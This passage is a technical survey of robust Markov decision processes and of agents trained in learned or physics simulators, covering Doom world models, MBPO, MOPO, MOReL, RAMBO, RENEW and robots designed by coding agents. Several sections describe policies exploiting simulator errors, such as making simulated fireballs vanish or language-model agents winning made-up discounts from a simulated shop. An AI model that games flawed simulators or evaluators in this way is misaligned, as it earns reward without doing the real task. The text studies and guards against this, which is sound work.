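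The opponent can give the worst outcome some probability even if it never occurred in the record. With 100 observations and the limit of 3.0 from the storm example, that probability can be as high as 3%. Hansen and Sargent's opponent, who is penalised for relative entropy measured in the other direction, could not give such an outcome any probability. Nilim and El Ghaoui allow either kind of set, so a planner who worries about events missing from the data has a reason to choose the likelihood set.

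They describe the extra computation as practically nil, because the search adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time. In the aircraft example, the robust algorithm took 8.32 seconds and the nominal one took 3.83.

### Why the errors have to be independent

The robust backup finds the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This works if the opponent's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choice for any other. An uncertainty set with this property is called (s, a)-rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, in which each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the other.

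Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it turns the opponent's task into an ordinary MDP. Once the planner has fixed a policy, the opponent chooses a distribution in each state, as if it were an action, to minimise the total reward. With a rectangular set, the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states, and this same independence makes an ordinary MDP easy to solve.

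Without this freedom, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting earlier work. An agent moves between towns along a fixed network of roads and earns 1 whenever it is at home. The opponent sets the transition probabilities so that the agent gets home as rarely as possible. The probabilities of entering each town must add up to one, as those of leaving it do, so the opponent cannot choose each town's probabilities independently. The opponent's best result, if the roads allow it, is a tour that visits every other town once before returning home. An algorithm that always found the worst case could therefore determine whether a network has such a tour, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

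The storm counts make sense as estimates only if the true probabilities stay the same, but it is hard to plan against an opponent who must fix them once for the whole flight. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore let the opponent choose again at every stage, which makes the worst case at least as bad. They prove that for discounted problems with rectangular sets, the difference between the two worst cases disappears as the horizon grows. That result does not cover a flight of a few stages, so its policy may be somewhat too cautious.

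### What happens when errors are shared

Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be in a northern or a southern corridor, and in each it must choose between the risky action and the safe one worth 87. A single storm will drift either north or south, so the risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 − *e* in one corridor and 0.9 + *e* in the other, where *e* lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Taking the risky action in both corridors is worth 90 on average for every value of *e*. A rectangular set allows a probability of 0.85 in both corridors at once, which is impossible here because the two probabilities always average 0.9. The robust backup therefore chooses the safe action in both corridors and gives up 3 on average.

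If the aircraft were certain to be in the northern corridor, the safe action would be the right robust choice, because 0.85 could then be the true probability. The best action in that corridor therefore depends on how likely the aircraft was to be in the southern one. A backup cannot account for this, because it computes the value of a state without considering where else the agent might have been. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, when the set includes all mixtures of its members, backups give the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the opponent can choose independently in each state.

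This condition still allows errors to be linked across the actions available in one state. Suppose that action A gives a reward of 100 with probability *p* and action B gives a reward of 100 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An (s, a)-rectangular set ignores the link, so the worst-case expected reward of each action is 30. An s-rectangular set keeps the link, and a policy that tosses a coin between A and B has an expected reward of 50 for any *p*. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, report that policies from s-rectangular sets typically perform better, for example when planners estimate the sets from data. But the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which Grand-Clément notes can be difficult to explain, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

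Another objection to s-rectangular sets used to be slow computation, because each backup required solving a separate optimisation problem with general-purpose software. Ho and colleagues break the backup into simpler problems that specialised methods can solve quickly. For uncertainty sets based on the sum of absolute errors, their approach computed backups 10 to 430 times faster than one leading commercial solver.

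Robust policies remain difficult to compute when states share uncertainty. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which restricting the opponent more tightly makes the policy less cautious but harder to compute. Some special cases are manageable. Ho and colleagues mention models in which a few factors determine all the transition probabilities, as a single wind forecast might for many storm zones. In another family, called "lightning does not strike twice", only a limited number of states can depart from the nominal model, like the budget of errors in a linear program.

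### No credit for learning

Robust MDPs can also be too cautious because they don't account for the planner learning which model is true. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a choice between two buttons. One button always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the planner doesn't know which is which. She chooses every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory is to press a button at random each time, which is worth 2.4. With memory, she can press one at random the first time and use the result to press the right one from then on, which is worth 4.3.

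The advantage disappears if the set also includes every mixture of the two models. The opponent can then choose the mixture in which each button works half the time, which leaves nothing to learn. Grand-Clément shows that convex s-rectangular sets, which contain all such mixtures, always have an optimal policy without memory. The standard sets, which contain the probabilities within some distance of the estimates, are usually convex and s-rectangular. A pilot who has seen a storm persist for five periods might reasonably revise her estimate of how long storms last, but with such a set the revision would not improve her guaranteed result.

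### Robustness through regularisation

In the linear programs, protecting against an ellipsoidal set meant adding a norm to each constraint. *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) gives a similar result for MDPs. Regularisation here means subtracting a penalty from the policy's value. The computer can calculate this penalty directly, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model.

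The simplest case is uncertainty about rewards. Suppose that in some state the policy takes action a with probability π(a), and the opponent can change the vector of rewards by any amount of length up to α. As with the ellipsoidal set, the most harmful change points directly against π, so that

worst expected reward = Σ π(a) r(a) − α√(Σ π(a)²).

The penalty is α for a policy that always takes the same action and α/√n for one that spreads its choices evenly over n actions. Guarding against this kind of error therefore favours policies that randomise.

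For transition probabilities, the opponent adds an error D(a, s′) to each probability, and the whole table of errors can have length up to β. The same argument gives a second penalty,

γβ√(Σ π(a)²) × √(Σ V(s′)²),

which depends on both the policy and the values, hence "twice regularized". The equivalence is exact for this set of errors, but the set includes impossible ones. Ho and colleagues object that the resulting "probabilities" may be negative or may not add up to one, which can make the policies too cautious. They add that the set must be small, with a size inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states.

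For the risky action, moving 0.05 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one is an error of length 0.071 and reduces the value by 5. The penalty for errors of that length is 7.1, because the opponent can take 0.071 from the good outcome without giving it to the bad one. If we add 1,000 to the value of both outcomes, the true worst-case loss is still 5, but the penalty rises to 105. Restricting the opponent to errors that add up to zero would bring the penalty back to 5.

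A popular method called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards randomness. (In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error.) It adds the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), to the reward in each state. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, asked which errors this protects against. In a single state, suppose the opponent can lower the reward of each action by δ(a), where a negative δ(a) raises it, subject to

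Σ e^(δ(a)) ≤ e^ε.

For any π, the largest average reduction under this limit is ε minus the entropy of π. The worst expected reward is therefore the nominal reward plus the entropy, minus ε. Because ε is constant, maximising the worst expected reward is the same as maximising the nominal reward plus the entropy.

With two actions and ε = log 2, the opponent can lower one reward by 0.5 only by raising the other by at least 1.05. An agent that picks each action half the time cannot lose on average from such changes, but one that always takes the same action can lose up to 0.69. The entropy bonus gives no comparable guarantee if both rewards fall together.

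Eysenbach and Levine have a weaker result for errors in the transition probabilities. It provides a lower bound on worst-case performance instead of an exact equivalence, and it requires a modified reward that includes the logarithm of the original reward and the entropy of the next state. The set of errors it covers also depends on the policy. An entropy bonus is therefore an easy way to guard against some errors, but a planner who needs protection against a specific one, such as storms that persist longer than estimated, has to check whether the set includes it.

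### Training against an adversary

A walking robot's state consists of continuous positions and speeds, so tables of transition probabilities are impractical. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy as a neural network and trains it in a simulator. The robust version also trains a second network as the opponent.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two opposing networks in turn, holding one fixed while the other improved. At each step, the first network moved a simulated robot's joints while the second applied forces at chosen points on its body. The second network's reward was the negative of the first's. The forces stand in for model error because a robot with an unexpectedly heavy torso accelerates differently, much as if somebody were pushing it.

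The tests covered five simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum, swimming and walking. Policies trained with an opponent performed better than policies trained without one when the robots' mass or the friction of the ground changed after training. They also scored better without any disturbance, so robustness did not visibly reduce performance in these tests. Robust optimisation cannot improve on the best possible policy for the original model, so ordinary training must have failed to find that policy.

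This protection is less certain than that of a robust MDP. Alternating training may not find the worst opponent, so a high score against the trained one does not guarantee a high score against the worst one. The uncertainty set covers only the model errors that the chosen forces can reproduce, and these may not include, for example, a delayed sensor. The method also needs a simulator in which the opponent can push the robot.

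*Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) removed this last requirement. The agent learns one model of the environment from its own experience and also trains a second, pessimistic model. Training adjusts the pessimistic model to make the current policy do badly, while a limit on relative entropy keeps it close to the first model. The agent then trains its policy in the pessimistic model, which is similar to the opponent in a robust MDP but uses neural networks instead of tables. In distorted versions of simulated movement tasks, these policies did notably better than policies trained without the pessimistic model.

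The relative-entropy limit keeps the opponent close to the learned model, so it offers little protection where that model is badly wrong. An agent that is still interacting with its environment can correct such errors by collecting more experience, but one that learns from a fixed dataset cannot, so it needs to be more pessimistic where the data are sparse.

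## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

A neural network can learn from a dataset to predict what tends to follow each action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point turns the network into a simulator, often called a world model. An agent can practise in it for millions of steps without damaging a robot or crashing a car. The learned simulator is then the nominal model, and training searches it far more thoroughly than a human tester could.

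### A Doom player trained on an imitation of the game

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play one level of the video game Doom. The player moves from side to side to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average reward over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750.

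1. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the present numbers, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far.
4. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates, adjusted the 1,088 weights of a simple controller to survive as long as possible in the second network's simulation.
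5. Ha and Schmidhuber then ran the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the search found movements that kept the simulated monsters from shooting in some games. If a fireball began to form, the player could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. The reward was correct, since survival was the goal in both the simulator and the real game, so the error was entirely in the simulator's transitions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode in a collection of 26 cases in which machine-learning systems' results surprised their developers.

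The simulator was vulnerable partly because it was trained on recordings of a random player. Such a player survives for only about 210 steps, so the recordings showed little of what happens when a player moves with purpose, and the network had to extrapolate. The controller also received the second network's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the internal state of the game engine. This access made it easier for the search to find movements that changed the memory to the controller's advantage.

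### Why the best simulated scores came with the worst real ones

Ha and Schmidhuber's main defence was to make the simulator more random. Their second network outputs several weighted bell curves instead of a single predicted frame. The simulator picks one curve according to the weights and draws the next frame from it. One curve might represent a monster shooting and another a monster standing still. A temperature setting, τ, changes the weights by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to one. It also widens the curves when τ is above 1 and narrows them when τ is below 1.

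Suppose the network assigns a 1% probability to a shot at each step. With τ = 1, the simulator uses that probability unchanged. With τ = 1.3, it rises to 2.8%. With τ = 0.5, it falls to 0.01%, or about one shot in five full-length games, and with τ = 0.1, shots almost never happen.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The figures after the ± signs show how much the scores varied.

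| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not given | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | not given | 820 ± 58 |

The top row probably shows a failure to train rather than an extreme case of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so nearly every controller reaches the limit of 2,100 and dodging gives no advantage. The search therefore produces an essentially untrained controller, which does about as well as random movement in the real game. The paper describes the result as worse than random, but with 100 games each, the difference of 17 steps is only about 1.4 standard errors. The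 simulator was badly wrong here, but every policy benefited from the error without having to learn to exploit it.

At a temperature of 1.00, the controller scored 277 steps more in the simulator than in the game. Some of that gap may come from exploitation and some from the simulator being too easy for any policy. The random policy's score in the simulator would help to separate the two, but the table doesn't include it. The fireballs' disappearance is better evidence of exploitation, because it happened only when the controller moved in particular ways.

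Randomness helps because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of simulated events fails when noise disturbs the sequence, whereas ordinary dodging still works. Random perturbations during training similarly improved the margins of learned controllers for Doyle's plant. But too much noise does harm. At a temperature of 1.30, the fireballs move erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Luck then accounts for more of each score, which makes it harder to tell a good controller from a bad one during the search. The resulting policy is cautious and its scores vary much less between games, but its average of 753 in the real game barely passes the threshold.

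A developer cannot use the simulated scores to choose a temperature, because each row comes from a different simulator. The highest simulated score was at 0.10, but Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 worked best when they tested agents in the real game.

They expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds, in which the agent plays the real game, the network learns from the new recordings, and training starts again. If the agent relies on a false prediction, its play in the real game then produces the data that correct that prediction. The next method combines these rounds with a limit on how far ahead the simulator runs.

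### Short simulated runs

The method is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), from Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*. They began with a guarantee of the form

true return ≥ simulated return − C,

where the return is the discounted total of rewards. If a new policy raises the simulated return by more than C, the true return must rise too.

Let ε be the model's error at each step, measured as the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any event. Let r be the largest possible reward. When a simulated run covers the whole task, model error alone contributes

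2γrε/(1 − γ)²

to C. With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and an error of 1%, this comes to 198. But no policy can earn more than r/(1 − γ) = 100, so the guarantee is worthless. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps here, and it enters the formula twice because an error can occur at any of about 100 steps and then affect about 100 later rewards.

MBPO therefore starts each simulated run from a state that the agent has really visited, and stops after k steps. This shifts some of the risk from the model to the data, because the real states come from an older policy. Let d measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and let ε now be the model's error under the new policy. The bound in Janner and colleagues then simplifies to

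C = 2r [ γᵏd/(1 − γ)² + kε/(1 − γ) ].

Longer runs reduce the first term, which reflects outdated data, and increase the second, which reflects model error. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the total exactly when γᵏd is larger than ε. With d = 0.05, ε = 0.04 and γ = 0.99, the best length is 23 steps. If ε is larger than d, the best length is zero, so the agent should not use the model.

Janner and colleagues first assumed that a model with error ε on the old policy's data could have an error of ε + 2d under the new policy, where d measures how much the policy has changed. That is always larger than d, so by their theory it was better not to use a model. They then measured the error directly and found that it grew more slowly than they had assumed as the policy changed, especially for models trained on more data. This justified short runs in practice, although the resulting bounds are still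 too loose to set the run length k precisely.

The working algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks, each on a different random sample of the real data.
2. Act in the real environment and add the results to the data.
3. Start many short simulated runs from real states, choosing a network at random for each prediction.
4. Improve the policy using the simulated results.

On simulated control tasks, MBPO needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. It has become a standard technique. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends mixing real transitions with simulated ones to limit the model's bias, though there are often 5 to 20 simulated transitions for each real one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the simulated runs according to where the model seems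 reliable, instead of treating all starting states alike.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

In medicine or driving, an agent may have to learn from old records alone, which rules out MBPO's second step. This is called offline reinforcement learning. *MOPO* (2020) keeps most of MBPO but subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

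Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error after action a in state s, and λ converts that error into lost reward. U(π) is the discounted total of u along policy π's simulated runs. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the simulated return without the penalty differs from the true return by at most λU(π). Subtracting the penalty therefore gives a figure that is never above the true return and at most 2λU(π) below it.

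Now let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and π any other policy. Then

true return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π ≥ true return of π − 2λU(π).

The middle step holds because π̂ was the best policy by the penalised measure. If π is the policy that produced the records, its U should be small because the model was trained on so much of its behaviour. MOPO therefore shouldn't do much worse than that policy, and it can do better if a better policy also stays where the model is accurate.

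Developers cannot use this guarantee directly. In its general form, λ equals γr/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99 and r = 1. A prediction error of 1% would then reduce the reward by 0.99, almost the largest reward a step can bring. Developers also have no u that is certain to cover the true error. For u, MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble assigns to its own prediction, and its developers tune λ by hand. The penalty depends on that one standard deviation, not on disagreement between networks as people often say, so it is small when every network makes a wrong prediction with a small standard deviation.

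The tests used records of simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert. The "mixed" records cover an agent's earlier training, and the "medium-expert" records combine mediocre and expert behaviour. Imitation means copying the recorded actions.

| Records | Robot | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Half-cheetah | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
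| Mixed | Hopper | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| Mixed | Walker | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Medium-expert | Half-cheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 |

MOPO did better than MBPO on 11 of the 12 sets of records in the full test. On the remaining one, the medium-expert hopper, it scored 23.7, while copying the records would have scored 111.9. According to the theory, this shouldn't happen with a valid u and λ, so at least one of the practical substitutes failed. The results also varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 38 for the half-cheetah score of 63.3.

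Researchers still use the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different training algorithm, which limits how much the policy can change at each update, and applies the result to real robots.

### Ending the run where the data end

*MOReL* (2020), published at the same time as MOPO, labels each state-action pair as either known or unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual test is whether the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. Any unknown pair sends the simulated agent to an added state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward, −κ. The policy then maximises its return in this altered MDP.

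If the model is exact in the known region, and −κ is no higher than the worst real reward, a policy's return in the altered MDP cannot exceed its true return. The altered MDP matches the real environment until the policy takes its first unknown action. After that, the altered MDP gives a reward of −κ at every step, and the real rewards are at least that high. A policy cannot gain from a false prediction in the unknown region because the simulator makes no predictions there. It can still exploit model errors in any region that the threshold wrongly classifies as known.

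MOReL can reject a route that MOPO accepts. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 a step, which is worth 50 with γ = 0.99, or cross a bridge, which takes two steps without reward, and then earn 1 a step, which is worth 98. The records cover both banks but not the bridge. If a developer has tuned MOPO's penalty to 10 for each step on the bridge, crossing is still worth 78, so MOPO's agent crosses. MOReL's agent stays because the first step on the bridge leads to HALT. It gives up 48 if the bridge is sound, but if the bridge exists only in the model, MOPO's agent falls into the river and loses the 50 it could have earned by staying.

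*MOPO* suggests that it may be an advantage for a policy to be able to take a few risky steps and then return to states the data covers. Which method does better depends on whether the model's predictions just outside the data tend to be right. MOReL's construction is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a new kind of model that ends simulated runs in unreliable regions, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in an MDP like MOReL's. The end state in this newer version gives zero reward instead of a large negative one, which is milder but gives less protection where real rewards can be negative.

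### An opponent that rewrites the model

MOPO and MOReL both need a measure of where the model is unreliable. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) avoids this by solving a version of the robust MDP, in which the policy is trained for the highest worst-case return over all models that fit the records about as well as the original learned model. Training alternates between improving the policy in the current model and changing the model's predictions so that this policy gets a lower return. Changes that make the model fit the records worse are penalised, so the model can barely change where records are plentiful but can become as unfavourable as training can make it where they are sparse.

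The altered model can predict that the agent will fall from the bridge, because no record contradicts this. But if the records show that similar bridges held, and the network treats them alike, predicting that this one collapses would also worsen the model's fit to those records. RAMBO's caution therefore depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar, whereas MOReL's depends on a threshold.

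The RAMBO paper reported state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks in 2022. It also proposed extending the idea to agents that continue to collect experience, and Herremans and colleagues did this in 2024 with their pessimistic model. As with other adversarial training, the alternating steps may not find the worst model in the set.

### Asking people which simulation looks real

All these defences try to stop the policy from relying on the model's errors, but leave the errors in place. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to repair the model instead, without collecting new recordings. Most people can see at once that a player has walked through a wall, even if they couldn't play the game well.

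A labeller compares two short simulated segments, A and B, and picks the more realistic one. If the model assigns them probabilities p(A) and p(B), the method assumes that

chance of picking A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose p(A) is 0.20 and p(B) is 0.05, so the formula predicts that the labeller will choose A 80% of the time. If A shows the player passing through a wall and the labeller chooses B, training lowers p(A) relative to p(B). The labeller must judge how realistic the segments are, not how successful the player is, because choosing the segment that reached the goal sooner would favour the walk through the wall and make the error worse.

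With randomly chosen comparisons, the method needed around a million labels to match a model trained on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by starting more of the simulated segments in states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. In a test on mazes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on 500 transitions, then gave each method 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly.

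| Maze | Before repair | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random comparisons made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random comparisons can overwrite predictions that were already right.

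A program, not people, labelled each segment by comparing it with the true outcome. Human labellers would make mistakes, and would probably miss errors less obvious than a missing wall. The experiments measured how accurately the repaired models made predictions, but not how well policies trained in them performed. This matters because a policy needs only one false gap in a wall to plan an impossible route, and in the largest maze about one transition in twenty was still wrong after the repair. RENEW has made simulators more accurate, but nobody has yet shown that its repairs prevent exploitation.

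### Planning again after every step

An agent can also use a learned model while it acts. In model predictive control, it simulates several sequences of actions, carries out only the first action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from five sequences suggested by a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. Across 24 simulated control tasks, adding this method to one strong existing agent raised its average score by 20.5%.

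Spieler and Behnke checked whether the agent exploited errors in its model by comparing predicted with actual returns over 30 test episodes. They did this on only one task, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small. The researchers suggest that the agent simulates too few steps for errors to build up, and that replanning corrects some of the errors that remain. The version they checked looked 15 steps ahead and included no penalty for uncertainty.

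Both explanations are plausible, but the check did not test them, since it had no comparison with longer plans or with an agent that didn't replan. On other tasks, longer plans sometimes reduced performance, which fits the first explanation. The small amount of search may also matter. This version evaluates the model 75 times per action, while an older planner in the same comparison evaluated it 120,000 times and so had far more chances to find a favourable error. The task may also have offered little to exploit. In the main results, this type of agent averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points on it, and a model can predict a low return accurately without being accurate about the states a better policy would reach.

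Replanning doesn't help when the model makes the same error at every step. If the model contains a false gap in a wall, the agent walks up to the wall, fails to pass, observes that it hasn't moved, and plans to walk through the gap again. It will keep repeating this unless it also updates the model.

A harder task, making a simulated dog run, gives some support to using ensembles as a warning. Spieler and Behnke found that episodes in which several value estimates disagreed strongly tended to have low returns, with a rank correlation of −0.80 under their planner, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed ranking. Disagreement was less closely related to the actual error in the estimates, with a correlation of 0.46. A penalty on disagreement would therefore catch some errors on this task and miss others.

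### Language models as websites and customers

Software agents now carry out tasks such as booking a trip or returning a purchase by clicking through web pages, calling other programs or talking to a customer. Practising on live sites is slow, and the agents can place real orders. Developers can instead use a language model as a learned simulator whose states are text. The model writes the page that would follow each click, the output of a program the agent calls or the customer's next message.

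A learned simulator of a shop or customer can make mistakes like the Doom simulator's. A simulated shop might accept a discount code that the agent has made up, because a page confirming the discount is a plausible next page. A simulated customer might accept an apology when a real one would insist on a refund. If training rewards completed tasks, it will reinforce whatever the simulated shop or customer accepts.

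A lower score on the live site does not establish that this has happened, because the simulator might be easier for every agent, like the Doom simulator at low temperature. To tell the difference, a developer has to score an agent in both the simulator and the live site, before and after training. Suppose two agents have these invented success rates.

| Agent | Simulated shop | Live shop |
|---|---|---|
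| Before training | 40% | 35% |
| After training, agent A | 70% | 50% |
| After training, agent B | 70% | 30% |

The 5-point gap before training measures the simulator's inaccuracy for an agent that has not adapted to it. After training, agent A's gap is 20 points, so some of what it learned works only in the simulator, but the training was still worthwhile. Training raised agent B's score in the simulator but lowered it in the live shop. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as this kind of reversal and proves that it is practically unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from.

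Testing the agent with a second language model as the customer is cheaper than recruiting people, but it may not reveal the problem, because two models trained on similar text may both play customers who are too patient. The same difficulty arose in the refugee-placement study, which scored one fitted model with another that had the same wrong form. A convincing test needs real customers or the live site for at least a sample of the tasks.

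Much of the existing evidence concerns only the accuracy of models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of video-generating models, in which 67,000 human annotations showed that violations of physics were common and that people judged them reliably. No policy was trained in those videos, so the benchmark provides no evidence about exploitation. The same paper gives a robotaxi accident as an example of exploitation. The car's software did not represent a pedestrian trapped underneath it, and the car drove on, dragging the pedestrian. This was a serious model error, but the paper gives no evidence that optimisation had favoured the behaviour because of the error.

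*Tycho* (2026) compares the accuracy of simulators with results in the real environment, though it uses puzzle games rather than websites. A language model plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose rules players have to discover for themselves, and while playing writes a Python program that simulates each game. Three versions of the agent used these programs in different ways, and a working program was available before 89%, 84% and 52% of their actions. The versions with more accurate simulators did not consistently score higher.

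Cost was one reason. With a limit of $100 per game, an agent that reasoned directly instead of building a simulator did better than two of the three versions, because the program had not yet helped enough to justify the money spent writing it. An agent can therefore do badly with a good simulator without exploiting any error in it.

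## Robots designed and trained in simulation

Robot designers often use a physics engine, a simulator that computes motion from the laws of mechanics instead of learning it from recordings. Its inputs include the shape and mass of each part, the friction between surfaces and the strength of the motors. The laws are reliable, but some of the inputs are guesses, and programmers leave out effects that are hard to compute, such as the bending of a plastic frame. Roboticists call the resulting difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap.

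### Fifteen passes and no crossings

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by building robots that AI agents had designed. Four coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, assembled small robots on the computer from a stock of about 3,000 bricks, gears, wheels and motors. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a ramp, a wall, a rope or a seesaw, at one of three levels of difficulty. An agent had 30 simulations to find a design that passed. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part of its own.

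The policy here is the robot together with its motor program, a list of timed commands. The robots have no sensors, so the program runs the same way whatever happens on the course. Engineers call this open-loop control.

To pass in simulation, a robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from the planned start, from 1 mm to one side of it, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. The researchers then built the passing designs by hand and filmed them on real copies of the courses. A real robot succeeded if it got across within three tries.

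The first simulator took its friction, joint strengths and motor power from public part data and estimates. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres gripped the boards less than the simulator assumed, long frames sagged until their joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of contact, and loads shifted on slopes. Some assumed numbers were far off. A friction pin, which holds two parts at an angle, resisted a twist of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5.

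### Correcting the simulator

One of the agents, Opus 5.5, then corrected the simulator. It asked the researchers for bench tests, such as tilting a board until a brick slid and hanging weights from a joint until it gave way. It also compared the films with simulated runs moment by moment and added physical effects that would explain the differences.

| What happened on the real course | What the agent added to the simulator |
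|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Brick joints that release under too much load |
| Stacked batteries peeled off on the steps | Joints that come apart gradually |
| The motor whined but the wheels never turned | Loosely built gears that slip |
| Cars tipped onto their free middle wheels over the gap | Axles that rub under load |

The agent fitted these changes to some of the films and checked them against others. The corrected simulator predicted 35 of 38 filmed outcomes, including 9 of the 10 in the second group. But the agent had also used the second group to decide which changes to keep, so new designs provide a better test. Of 86 new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 57 crossed the real course, or 66%. The rate was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle one and 42% at the hardest. (The researchers built 135 robots in all, but the others were for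 calibration, redesigns and separate tasks.)

Most of the robots that still failed at the two easier levels stalled at a step, edge or wall, fell off, tipped over or were left hanging under the rope. Nehme and colleagues trace these failures to uneven assembly, inaccurate models of the courses, gear trains built too tight, bending frames, timing, and parts that worked loose. A simulation of a perfectly assembled robot cannot reproduce some of these faults. The researchers built each design only once, so they could not tell whether a robot failed because of its design or because of how it was built.

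### Redesigning after a filmed failure

At the two easier levels, 49 of 67 designs (73%) crossed. The researchers sent the films of the other 18 back to the agents that had designed them. An agent could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the correction made the failed design fail in simulation as it had in the film. A redesign also had to pass at least three of five simulations in which the motors and uncertain parameters were randomly altered. In one case, Opus 5.5 saw its spoked wheels spinning against a bump and lowered the friction of hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30. It then designed a robot with wheel-like legs driven by a worm gear, and this robot crossed.

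Thirteen of the 18 failures became successes, which raised the share of designs that crossed from 73% to 93%. However, much of this rise may come from having a second attempt. The agents found 17 redesigns that qualified for building, and 13 of them (76%) crossed, hardly more than the rate for first designs. The failed tasks were probably harder than average, so the films may well have helped, but the study had no comparison group of agents that redesigned without seeing the films.

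### Simulator error or optimisation pressure

The first 15 failures prove that the original simulator was badly wrong, but not that the search had exploited its errors, because a casually assembled car would have slipped on the boards too. The failures with the Doom simulator at low temperature don't prove exploitation either. To measure the effect of optimisation, researchers would have to compare designs that agents had optimised to different degrees.

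In the published results for the easiest level, 16 of the 20 designs that passed within ten simulations crossed the real course, compared with 14 of the 19 that took longer. If longer searches had mainly exploited the simulator's errors, the second group should have done much worse. But this is a rough check. The groups are small, and the number of simulations is a crude measure of optimisation, partly because harder obstacles take more simulations to pass.

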